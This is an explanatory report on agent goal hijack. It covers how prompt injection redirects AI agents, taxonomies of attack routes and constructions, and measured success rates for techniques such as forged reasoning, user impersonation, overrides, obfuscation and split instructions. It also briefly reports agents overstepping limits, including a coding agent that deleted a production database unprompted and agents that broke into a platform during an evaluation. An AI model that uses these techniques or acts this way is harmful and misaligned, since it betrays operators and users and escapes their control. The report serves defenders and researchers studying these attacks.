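# Agent Goal Hijack: How Attackers Redirect AI Agents, and Why Coverage of Every Route Matters

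## How an agent takes its goal from text

Agent goal hijack is an attack in which an outsider gets an AI agent to work towards something that neither its user nor the organisation running it asked for. An agent here is a language model (a program that takes in text and produces more text) run in a loop. It plans, uses other software to act, reads the results, and plans again. The attack depends on how an agent gets its goal, which an ordinary AI office assistant can illustrate.

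Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent with access to their mail and calendars. The company is the operator, which means it deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions, called the system prompt. An employee then types a request for a summary of the day's email.

### The loop and the context

The software around the model builds the first input from the standing instructions, a description of each tool (list messages, open a message, send a message) and the employee's request. A language model only produces text, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. To use a tool, it writes a call with the right parameters, and the surrounding software, which holds the credentials and the working code, runs the call.

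The model's first output is a short structured request for the messages received since midnight. The software runs it, gets fourteen subject lines, adds them to the input and sends the whole input to the model again. The second output is a request for the text of the messages, which the software fetches and adds in the same way. On the third pass, the model writes a summary instead of a tool call, and the loop stops.

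*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex appends each tool result to the prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its final message. Codex also has a tool for recording a plan, and it adds a record of that call to the prompt too.

The context is all the text the model reads before choosing its next step. By the third pass, the office assistant's context holds text from several hands:

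| Text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The operator |
| Tool descriptions | The operator or the tool's supplier |
| Request for a summary | The employee |
| Earlier plans and tool calls | The model |
| Subject lines and message bodies | Whoever sent mail that day |

Anyone who knows the employee's address can write in the last row.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. At round k, the model selects an action a_k, either a tool call or "stop", from a distribution π(a_k | c_{k−1}) that depends on the context so far, c_{k−1}. The tool returns an observation y_k, and the software appends the latest reasoning, action and observation to c_{k−1} to form c_k. The user's task is only one item in the context. No separate variable stores the goal, and no step in the basic loop checks an action against it. The agent's goal at round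 k depends on how the model interprets c_{k−1}, so new text can change the goal even though the user's task is still in the context, unaltered.

Planted text stays in an agent's context after it arrives. If a hostile sentence enters with the second tool result, the model reads it again at the third step and at every later one. Wen and colleagues tested for this effect in AgentDojo, a public test suite of simulated workplaces, using an agent with no defences. In tasks of four rounds, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text first appeared in round one, 15.4% in round two, 5.9% in round three and never in round four. Rereading is a natural explanation, but probably not the only one, because an agent also has fewer actions left to redirect when the text arrives late.

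Every model has a context window, which limits how much it can take in at once. When a Codex session passes a set threshold, the software replaces the history with a shorter version. Bolin writes that in an early implementation, the model summarized the history and the summary became the new input. An agent on a long job may therefore be working from a paraphrase of its own history.

### Labels that the model must interpret

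Developers try to distinguish text by who wrote it. The software attaches a role to each item, and Bolin lists four in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly gives each instruction an authority level, and developers train models to follow such rankings.

Before the model processes a conversation, the software flattens it into one sequence of tokens, which are numbered word fragments. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), only markers in that sequence, the role labels, distinguish system instructions from user requests and tool outputs, and nothing in the model's architecture separates them. The model processes the body of an email the same way it processes the operator's rules. An outsider cannot normally insert a genuine marker, because the software adds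 those. But a marker affects the model only through what the model learned in training, and so does the wording of the email.

This makes prompt injection possible, which means planting text that a model obeys as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to give one. In the office example, a fifteenth message might come from a stranger and end with a line, written as though by the employee, asking for recent invoices to be sent to an outside address. The *Technical Blog* of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first published in January 2025, describes such attacks as the latest form of an old computer security problem, in which systems do not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

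*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists restoring the separation between instructions and data as an open research problem, without settling whether it is possible. The simplest policy, following no instruction that arrives as data, fails when an employee says "do what Anna asks in her email", because the agent must then find the instructions in the data and decide which to follow. Even perfect separation would not stop an attacker from putting a false account number in an email, because the email contains no instruction and the agent can still use the number as the argument of a payment call.

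### Role confusion

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the label matters compared with the wording inside four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect. They used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of each token, in this case its role, from the numbers the model computes for that token.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and wrapped each one in five labels in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. Since only the label changed, the probe could learn only from the label's effect on the model's internal state. In ordinary conversations, text labelled "user" also sounds like a user, so the probe could have relied on either the label or the style. For a token t with internal state h_t, the probe gives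 a probability for each role. The team calls the probability of the user role, P(user | h_t), "Userness".

They then ran the probes on 200 real conversations. User messages under their proper label scored between 84% and 99.7% Userness, depending on the model. Next, they relabelled the same messages as tool output, the label an email body has in the office example. If the models had relied on the label, Userness would have dropped to about zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the score for "tool" never reached 20%. The label did have some effect (in one model Userness fell from 99.7% to 87.6%), but the style of the text had a much larger one.

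To test whether this matters for attacks, the team asked an agent to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to upload a file of credentials. They kept the command the same but framed it in 212 different ways. Some framings stated that the text came from the user, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some gave no hint of a source. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose almost steadily with the command's Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Framings that named the user as the source scored especially high on the probe, making up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness.

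Userness still predicted attack success when Ye and colleagues controlled for the declared role in a logistic regression (coefficient 6.01, standard error 1.30). This counts against the possibility that those framings are simply better attacks and happen to have higher Userness. Userness is measured from 0 to 1, and a rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

Their experiments with forged reasoning, in which the attacker's text imitates the private notes a model writes to itself before answering, give better evidence of cause. When the team reworded the forgeries in ordinary prose without changing the argument, the success rate on a set of harmful chat requests fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

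The study probed only four mid-sized models, and the rise from 2% to 70% comes from one of them, gpt-oss-20b. Perceived role also does not fully determine whether an attack succeeds. In a separate test with 100 web pages, a plain planted command succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time against most models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having memorised familiar attacks rather than correctly identifying the command's source. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised success to between 56% and 70%, which fits this explanation, but the probes do not test it directly.

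A later study, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), adapted the role probe to two newer open models and scored how closely planted text resembled system-level text. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with 0.5 equal to a coin toss. The figures were 0.82 and 0.80 for attacks that worked, and 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed. The direction agrees with the earlier result, but this is not a replication, because the probe measured a different role and the researchers had strengthened part of the attack set until it succeeded.

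In the same paper, PIShield, a detector trained to tell injected from clean text, showed the opposite pattern. On one of the models, its detection score was 0.90 for failed attacks and only 0.64 for successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to notice and also easy for the model to refuse. Anyone reporting test results therefore has to state whether the test measures the presence of an injection or its success.

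### Attack success rate and false positives

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the adversary's goal. Evaluators compute it per attempt or per scenario. An attempt is one run of one attack. A scenario, in CAISI's usage, pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious task hidden in the data, and attackers may try the same scenario many times. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

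If an attacker makes twenty attempts in each of ten scenarios and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario, meaning the share of scenarios with at least one success, is 10% if all ten successes fall in one scenario and 100% if each scenario has one. The rate per attempt is therefore the same for an agent with a single weak spot as for one that is vulnerable in every scenario.

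Real tests show the same divergence between the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken. In July 2026, Anthropic published tests of its Claude Opus 5 model (newer Claude models have since appeared) in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Without extra safeguards and with extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding tasks and 0.54% in tasks where the model operates a computer's screen. Although these rates are nearly equal, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, compared with 1 of the 14 screen scenarios.

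Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed, but by less than a simple calculation suggests. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 1% attack repeated 100 times would succeed with probability 63%. CAISI repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each against an agent running a Claude model from October 2024, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Applied to the average, the formula predicts nearly 100%. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, and repetition helped little with those. Even so, a low success rate offers little protection when there are enough attackers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against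 every model.

Defences also make false positives, which means they treat harmless text or actions as attacks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items they get wrong in this way. Even a low rate can produce many false positives, because most items are harmless. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages for the office assistant, and one of them is hostile. If the filter stops 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless messages, it will stop about ten harmless messages for each attack it stops.

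Wen and colleagues point out that such filters can flag legitimate requests from third parties and remove information the task needs. This is a serious problem for email, where a colleague's "please send me the slides by Friday" is an instruction from someone other than the user and also the line the employee most needs to find in the summary.

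## What goal hijack is and how its routes are classified

The term "goal hijacking" predates the AI agents it now describes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) dates prompt injection to September 2022, when Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older way of smuggling commands into a database. According to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), Perez and Ribeiro divided such attacks into goal hijacking and prompt leaking that same year. Prompt leaking gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions, while goal hijacking gets it to do a different task.

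In 2022 that task was usually to write text, so a hijacked model wrote the wrong text. For example, a translation program might print the attacker's sentence instead of a translation. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, still describes goal hijacking as "shifting the model's response to meet the attacker's requirements".

### OWASP's definition and Microsoft's

OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of serious software security risks, gave the phrase "agent goal hijack" its current meaning. On December 9, 2025, OWASP (2025) published a top ten list of security risks for applications built on agents, with Agent Goal Hijack in first place under the code ASI01. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, defines it in the slide deck *Agentic Security*: "Attackers manipulate an agent's natural-language input to affect and alter its intended goals".

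That slide is labelled "Release Candidate". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the published entry a little differently, as malicious content that alters "an agent's objectives or decision path". Including "decision path" widens the definition to cover attacks that leave the objective unchanged. For example, an agent asked to book a hotel might still book one, but choose it because a hostile web page steered the search.

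Microsoft defines goal hijacking more narrowly. In June 2026 the company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, revised an April 2025 taxonomy of agent failures and added seven entries. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* says that goal hijacking uses instructions that seem to belong to the legitimate task, "silently redirecting the agent's terminal goal, without fully compromising the underlying agent". The terminal goal is the end the agent is working towards, as opposed to the steps on the way.

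A blunt order to drop all earlier instructions fits OWASP's definition but not Microsoft's, because it does not look like part of the task. Microsoft also has separate entries for material an adversary plants early in a session to bias later steps and for a compromised agent that claims permissions it does not have. Under ASI01, Sotiropoulos includes instructions hidden in documents, emails and the output of other agents. A company that sorted the same incidents under both schemes would probably count more goal hijacks under OWASP's, so totals from the two are not comparable.

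### A working definition

Three conditions cover what the two definitions have in common and include the blunt attacks as well:

1. An adversary, someone with no authority to set the agent's task, deliberately causes the change.
2. The agent pursues an objective that departs from the one its operator and user set.
3. The agent acts on that objective with its own authority, using its tools, its credentials or its standing as the operator's representative.

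The condition about the objective is harder to apply to direct injection, because the adversary is the user. A customer who talks a shop's support agent into an undeserved refund hijacks the operator's goal, even though the agent is, in a sense, doing what its user asked. The operator, not the customer, has the authority to decide who gets a refund.

The condition about authority separates goal hijack from an ordinary break-in. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI01 with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider sends an email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them out of the company. The attacker never logs in, and the assistant uses the employee's permissions.

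A hijacked agent's action does not have to be a tool call. In *OWASP ASI01*, Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey describe a hypothetical shopping assistant that reads an instruction hidden in a supplier's product description and then tells customers that competing products are subject to a safety recall. Telling customers this counts as an action because the assistant speaks in the shop's name. If an agent reads a planted instruction but carries on with its task, the attack has reached the agent's context but failed.

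*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns very similar conditions into a procedure for auditors. It represents an agent's run as a graph that links records of goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. The auditor starts from a goal that differs from the original prompt or goes beyond its scope. They follow the links backwards to see whether the goal came from untrusted outside input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent, then follow them forwards to confirm that the new goal drove later actions.

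This procedure is practical because it looks for an untrusted origin, which logs can show. Logs usually can't show an adversary's intent, so the procedure leaves it out and would also flag an agent that misread a supplier's clumsy but honest email. Deciding whether such a case is an attack requires evidence from outside the agent's records.

### Jailbreaks, tool misuse, poisoned memory and rogue agents

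A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define jailbreaks by their target, the model's safety training, and prompt injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an operator or user. Many attacks fit both definitions, but some fit only one. Making a translation tool write code is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because writing code is harmless. Getting forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override.

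Brodt and colleagues instead treat injection as the step that gets the attacker's text into the context, and jailbreaking as the step that overcomes whatever stops the model from obeying it, including the operator's explicit prohibitions. When a customer argues a support agent out of a rule in its system prompt, Damianakis and Psounis therefore classify this as injection, while Brodt and colleagues classify it as jailbreaking.

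Goal hijack does not depend on who is right about this. Brodt and colleagues note that injection alone may be enough if the planted text asks for something the model would normally do. Forwarding an email is such a request, as are most of the actions that make an office assistant worth attacking.

Goal hijack differs from tool misuse (OWASP's ASI02), which concerns what an agent does with its legitimate tools rather than why. One incident can involve both, and Bhavsar and colleagues place the harm a hijacked agent does with a tool under ASI02. But tool misuse can also happen without an attacker. Shah's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* lists ambiguous prompts among its causes, and an agent that deletes live records because someone told it to "clean up" has misused a tool without being hijacked.

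Memory poisoning (ASI06) plants text in a store that the agent consults in later sessions. The name refers to where the text sits and how long it lasts. The text may contain only a false belief, but if it contains a new goal, it is also a means of goal hijack.

Bhavsar and colleagues assign agents that drift "without an attacker driving the change" to ASI10, rogue agents. OWASP's own material separates rogue agents from hijacked ones less clearly. Sotiropoulos lists repeated injections among the causes of a rogue agent, and one of Shah's examples is an agent that goes on leaking data after a single injection. That example would satisfy all three conditions for a hijack.

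A better example of unprompted misbehaviour is the Replit incident, in which a coding agent invented a maintenance task for itself, without any planted instructions, and deleted a production database. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement of the list by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, also places this incident under ASI10. Researchers call the slower form of such misbehaviour goal drift, which *Inherited Goal Drift* defines as "agents' tendency to deviate from an original objective". That study found recent models largely robust to drift in a simulated stock-trading environment, even under adversarial pressure, but the robustness was brittle. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit the same weakness that makes an agent drift unaided.

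### Cases at the edge

Suppose an attacker sends the office assistant a forged email saying only that a supplier has a new bank account. When the employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice, the money goes to the attacker. An adversary is involved and the agent acts with its own authority, but its objective is still to pay the supplier, and its plan would look right to the employee. Under the working definition, this is fraud through false data, not goal hijack, although OWASP's phrase "decision path" could be stretched to cover it.

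This case is excluded because it needs a different defense. The email contains no instruction, so stopping the payment requires checking the email's claim, for example by calling the supplier. Testing only for hijack therefore doesn't show that a team's payments are safe.

Goal hijack is harder to distinguish from feeding an agent false facts when a false fact changes what the agent sets out to do. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack, perhaps because someone injected a false alert, and other agents then shut down parts of the network. The agents are still trying to protect the network, as their operator wants. But the operator would not have asked for the shutdown, and if an attacker forged the alert to cause it, the attacker chose that task. This case is closer to hijack than the false account number is, but reasonable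 people could classify it either way.

Many attacks leave the user's task intact and add one step. For example, an assistant asked for a summary writes it but also forwards invoices. *Agent Goal Hijack*, a glossary entry by the security company Zealynx, counts this as hijack, and under the audit procedure an expanded task qualifies just as a replaced one does. Microsoft's "terminal goal" fits these attacks less well, because the agent still reaches its original goal.

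The definition of goal hijack has to include attacks that add a task to the user's original one, because a definition that required the agent to abandon its task would exclude many of the successful attacks that researchers have measured. For example, a standard attack in AgentDojo, a suite of simulated workplaces, poses as the user and asks the agent to do one more thing before the original task. These attacks may be more dangerous than those that replace the task, since a user whose request was completed well has little reason to look further.

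*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an attacker could redirect an agent without planting any text. The company Manifold Security studied Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which had nine built-in tasks that each started when the user clicked. The assistant did not check that a click was real, so any other browser extension could forge one with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical where the user had let the assistant act without asking.

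Sotiropoulos's definition requires manipulated language, and Microsoft's requires adversarial instructions, so neither covers the forged click. The working definition covers it because an adversary gave the agent a task that its user had not asked for, and the agent carried it out with the user's access. Anthropic wrote the task's wording, so a filter that scanned it for injected text would have found nothing wrong. Prompt injection is the usual means of goal hijack, but not the only one.

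The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, does not fit the definition of goal hijack, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a security evaluation and no outside adversary had given them that goal.

### Galileo's seven variants and OWASP's own wording

The most detailed list of routes comes from Bhavsar and colleagues at Galileo, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. They name seven variants of goal hijack. They say they drew the list from the ASI01 entry and a companion OWASP document on threats and mitigations, but in their article's question-and-answer section they write that "OWASP documents seven". Whether the list is OWASP's own matters to anyone who tests against it as a standard.

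OWASP's wording supports most of the items. Velida, in *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents*, quotes the entry's recommended defences, which name "emails, calendar invites, uploaded files, external APIs, browsing output, and peer-agent messages". Velida's paraphrase of the definition also includes deceptive tool outputs and gradual poisoning over several turns. The table compares these with Galileo's list.

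| Galileo's variant | Nearest match in OWASP's entry | What the variant's name refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | "user-provided text" (quoted) | Channel |
| Injection through retrieved documents | "retrieved content" (quoted) | Channel |
| Injection through external channels | "emails, calendar invites" (quoted) | Channel |
| Multi-turn manipulation | Gradual poisoning over several turns (paraphrased) | Timing |
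| Drift through scheduled prompts | Calendar invites that influence priorities (paraphrased) | Timing |
| Cross-agent propagation | "peer-agent messages" (quoted) | Number of agents |
| Deceptive tool output | Deceptive tool outputs (paraphrased) | Channel |

In Shah's summary of the OWASP document, the match for Galileo's scheduled prompts is calendar invites that influence scheduling or prioritisation. Lakera, another security company, likewise reads OWASP as saying that a malicious invite can change which task an agent selects. Both fit Galileo's variant, but neither mentions its defining feature, a trigger that fires repeatedly.

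The match for cross-agent propagation is also partial. A message from another agent is one more place where planted text can arrive, but Galileo's variant covers the next step, in which a hijacked agent passes its new goal to other agents as a legitimate assignment and each acts on it with its own permissions. Nearly all the elements of Galileo's classification therefore come from OWASP, but the division into seven variants is Galileo's.

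### Channel, timing and hops

The seven names describe different aspects of an attack, as the table's last column shows, so one attack can fit several of them. Describing each attack on three separate dimensions avoids this overlap. The channel is how the adversary's influence enters, either through the agent's own user input or through something else the agent takes in. The timing may be a single event, a gradual build-up over several steps, or a recurring trigger. The number of hops is the number of handovers between agents from the planted text to the harmful act.

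A stranger might send an employee a repeating calendar invitation with an instruction hidden in its description. The office's AI assistant reads the day's calendar every morning to prepare a briefing, so it reads the instruction each time. It follows the instruction by asking a second agent, which books travel, to make a reservation that benefits the stranger, and the second agent pays with a company card.

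This attack uses an external channel, has recurring timing and involves one hop. In Galileo's list it belongs under external channels, scheduled prompts and cross-agent propagation, so someone counting incidents by variant would have to record it three times or pick one label arbitrarily.

Because the variants overlap, a claim that a product misses most of them can make the gap in its protection look larger than it is. The company could stop this attack by scanning invitations as they arrive, by noticing that the assistant has begun to behave differently each morning, or by checking bookings that one agent requests from another. A good scan of incoming invitations would also stop some recurring and cross-agent attacks, even if it wasn't designed to.

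Attacks with the same timing can use different channels. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026), a test of agents for chemistry and materials science, defines "intent hijacking" as an attack in which the adversary controls later user turns. A program reads the agent's last reply and writes the next message, gradually shifting the interpretation of a harmless task towards a hazardous one. The test excludes anything written into tool results or memory, which is a sensible way to isolate one effect. But an attacker could also spread the shift over a series of emails, and a good score on this test would be little evidence that an agent could resist that.

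Attacks can also be timed in less familiar ways. Brodt and colleagues describe planted instructions that stay dormant until the user types an ordinary phrase, such as a thank-you. The delay defeats a defence in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted data, because the instruction takes effect in a later round. Two channels, four timings and the choice between one agent and several already give sixteen combinations. Terms such as "multi-turn" or "cross-agent" each specify only one of these three choices.

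Some vendors divide the channels more finely. Adversa AI uses five boundaries that untrusted input can cross: user input, retrieved content, tools, other agents and configuration files. Including configuration files is useful because the other lists barely cover attackers who can edit an agent's settings. The company describes its classes as mutually exclusive. This is true of a single crossing, but an instruction that arrives in a document and is then passed on in a message between agents crosses two boundaries.

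### Sorting attacks by how the text is built

Damianakis and Psounis leave the route out entirely. Their taxonomy, PIATLAS, sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. They write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, which includes documents, tool outputs, memory and messages from other agents. The attacker inserts a text x into u (direct injection) or into a part of d (indirect injection), and the model produces a response R. The attacker looks for the x that maximises

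Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True],

where JUDGE is a fixed test of whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the rules the model should follow. The probability reflects the fact that a model can respond differently to the same input.

PIATLAS then holds the attacker's request constant and identifies six other things in x that the attacker could change to get the agent to comply. It makes each one a class.

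| Class | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order that cancels earlier ones |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A counterfeit tool result |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | A request in cipher |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the user's boss |
| Scenario framing | The situation | An imaginary world with other rules |
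| Output coercion | The form of the response | A ban on asking for confirmation |

The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 finer variants. Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a heuristic and publish conditions for changing it. A seventh class would need, among other things, a mechanism that no existing class covers and at least three independent sources. They also checked 44 earlier classification schemes, with 1,488 categories in total, and found none that required a seventh class. The check was broad, but the taxonomy's designers did the sorting themselves.

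PIATLAS's boundary between structural spoofing and social engineering looks doubtful given the role experiments by Ye and colleagues. PIATLAS classes a fake role label as structural spoofing because the label changes the apparent source of the text. It classes the same claim in ordinary prose ("this is the user speaking") as social engineering because prose gives the model a reason. But prose that named the user scored high on Userness in those experiments, so both forms may work by changing the apparent source. The taxonomy's rules allow merging two classes if models turn out to handle them in a single decision.

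To see what real attacks look like, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. A language model labelled 8,663 of them, quoting the words that justified each label. The first author labelled a sample of 300 without seeing the model's labels. Agreement between the two was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels therefore closely follow the author's reading of the taxonomy, but this comparison doesn't test whether an outsider would read it the same way.

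Among 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, the typical one combined two classes and three techniques, and 77% used only one or two classes. The other 4,000 labelled texts came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant with live defences. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) finds that these attackers favoured structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering, which the benchmarks rarely test. It also uses the taxonomy to steer an automated attacker.

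How an injection is constructed is independent of its channel, timing and hops. Damianakis and Psounis describe injection between agents and through memory as "new channels carrying familiar constructions", and an attacker can use nearly the same counterfeit tool result in an email or a shared document. A defence can therefore miss a technique even if it covers every route, and recognising every technique doesn't help if it leaves a route such as calendar invitations unchecked.

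The taxonomy is least useful for gradual manipulation. It labels each turn separately and treats the order of turns as part of delivery, so it can describe the pressure in any one message but not the direction of the whole conversation. It also covers only text, so it cannot classify a forged click.

### Sorting attacks by stage

Brodt and colleagues divide an attack by what it has accomplished so far. They argue that prompt injections have come to resemble malware, which they call promptware, and they adapt the "kill chain" that security analysts use to describe an intrusion. It has seven stages:

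1. Initial access, when the planted text enters the context.
2. Privilege escalation, when a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals.
3. Reconnaissance, when the planted text makes the application reveal what it can reach.
4. Persistence, when the text lodges in memory or in a document store.
5. Command and control, when the attacker can send fresh instructions.
6. Lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
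7. Actions on the objective, such as stealing data or making a payment.

In promptware, the prompt itself carries out reconnaissance after it arrives, whereas in a conventional intrusion the attacker studies the target before breaking in. Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a strict classification, and say that attackers may skip, merge or reorder the stages.

Goal hijack begins when the agent adopts the planted objective and lasts until someone restores the original goal, so it is not one of the chain's seven stages. The agent may adopt the objective as soon as the text enters its context, or only after a jailbreak. The dimensions of a route do have counterparts in the chain. The channel belongs to initial access, a recurring trigger is one form of persistence, and hops between agents are lateral movement. The chain is useful because it gives a defender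 several places to interrupt an attack that has already got in.

Brodt and colleagues applied the chain to 36 studies and incidents. They report that attacks on working products went from three stages to five over three years. They count at least 21 documented attacks that passed through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction, so the exact number is uncertain. The sample also consists of prominent cases, and elaborate attacks attract more attention than simple ones, so it shows that attacks with many stages exist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

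### How much the security frameworks cover

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared sixteen AI security frameworks against a list of 193 threats in nine categories, and scored each framework's coverage of each threat on a three-point scale. OWASP's work on agents had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. Five threats were not covered by any of the frameworks.

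The abstract also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's leading score of 65.3%. The scoring scale probably explains the discrepancy. If scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, then 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below the 2 that the study treats as the minimum to expect. On that scale, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still score 33%, so OWASP would still lead, but its score would not mean that its guidance addresses two thirds of the threats.

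Nguyen and colleagues built their list of threats by having a generative model propose about 1,700 candidates from a technical description of multi-agent systems, and a certified practitioner reviewed the results. They told the model to leave out risks already documented for single AI systems, so the comparison has little bearing on cases like a customer typing a hostile instruction into one support agent. The list also includes many threats unrelated to goal hijack, such as approval requests timed to arrive when nobody is at work.

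A high score means that a framework's documents discuss a threat. Only tests on working agents can show whether an organisation that follows the guidance would stop the attack.

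## Direct injection through the user's input

In direct injection, the attacker is the agent's own user, who types the attack into the same input box as every other customer. The victim is usually the operator, as with the undeserved refund, or a third party, such as a hotel guest whose bill the agent shows to a stranger.

A test on a live agent produced both kinds of harm. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI then tested it on an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

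*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the attacker's message as an ordinary request with a malicious instruction added to it, and assumes that the attacker cannot alter the standing instructions, the model or the tools. This description fits less well when a customer asks for money they are not owed, because the whole request is the attack.

### Why detection is not enough

Suppose two airline customers send a support agent the same message, asking it to waive the fee for changing a flight. The airline cancelled the first customer's flight, so its rules allow the waiver, while the second customer just prefers a later departure. A detector that reads only the message can't tell which customer qualifies, because that depends on the booking record and the airline's rules.

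This makes direct injection a problem of authorisation (deciding what a particular person may have) as well as detection (deciding whether a text is an attack). Detection still helps with messages that few honest customers would send, such as a command written in code. But an instruction, which is at least a weak warning sign in a web page, is normal in a user's message.

Ying and colleagues built AgentVisor, a defence in which a second model reviews each tool call before it runs. The model checks whether the operator's instructions permit the tool, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. When the team removed the permission check, the success rate of direct attacks rose from zero to 38.95%.

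The other two checks compare the call with the user's request, but in direct injection the adversary wrote that request. If a support agent is allowed to issue refunds, a refund for a customer with no claim to one would probably pass all three checks, unless the standing instructions specify who qualifies.

### What each family of attack exploits

Most direct attacks exploit a behavior the agent needs to be useful. In an override, for example, the attacker tells the agent that its earlier rules no longer apply. Agents have to accept changed instructions because users change their minds, and under OpenAI's policy a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority. The attacker tries to make a later instruction replace one of higher authority.

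Attackers can impersonate an authority, such as a regional manager or a chief medical officer, because a chat gives the agent little to check an identity against. They can also use role play to give the agent a new identity with different duties. This works because operators also define their agents by describing a role, so the model has learned to adopt one from a description.

Obfuscation disguises the request, for instance by encoding it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. This works when a capable model can decode text that a safety check doesn't recognise. Split instructions break the request into harmless-looking fragments for the agent to join, so the forbidden request doesn't appear in full until then. The fragments can all be in one message, whereas gradual persuasion needs a longer conversation.

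### Profit-seeking attacks on customer service

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested these families in December 2025 on simulated customer-service agents for ten services: a car dealer, a bank, an online shop, a healthcare portal, an airline, an electronics retailer, a second-hand marketplace, a property-rental site, a hotel front desk and a games store. The 100 attack messages were attempts to get things like waived fees, free upgrades and other people's records.

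Five models each wrote one reply to every message. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then judged every reply on a scale from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success for the attacker. The rates below are adjusted for differences between services and between judges.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
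| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 more than twice as often as against GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

Split instructions succeeded most often, at 26.2%. Adversarial suffixes, which add nonsense characters or extra pressure to the end of a request, came next at 19.3%. Role play and obfuscation each succeeded 12.3% of the time. Zhang counted impersonated authority as role play. Overrides succeeded least often, at 10.2%, perhaps because models have seen so many of them in training.

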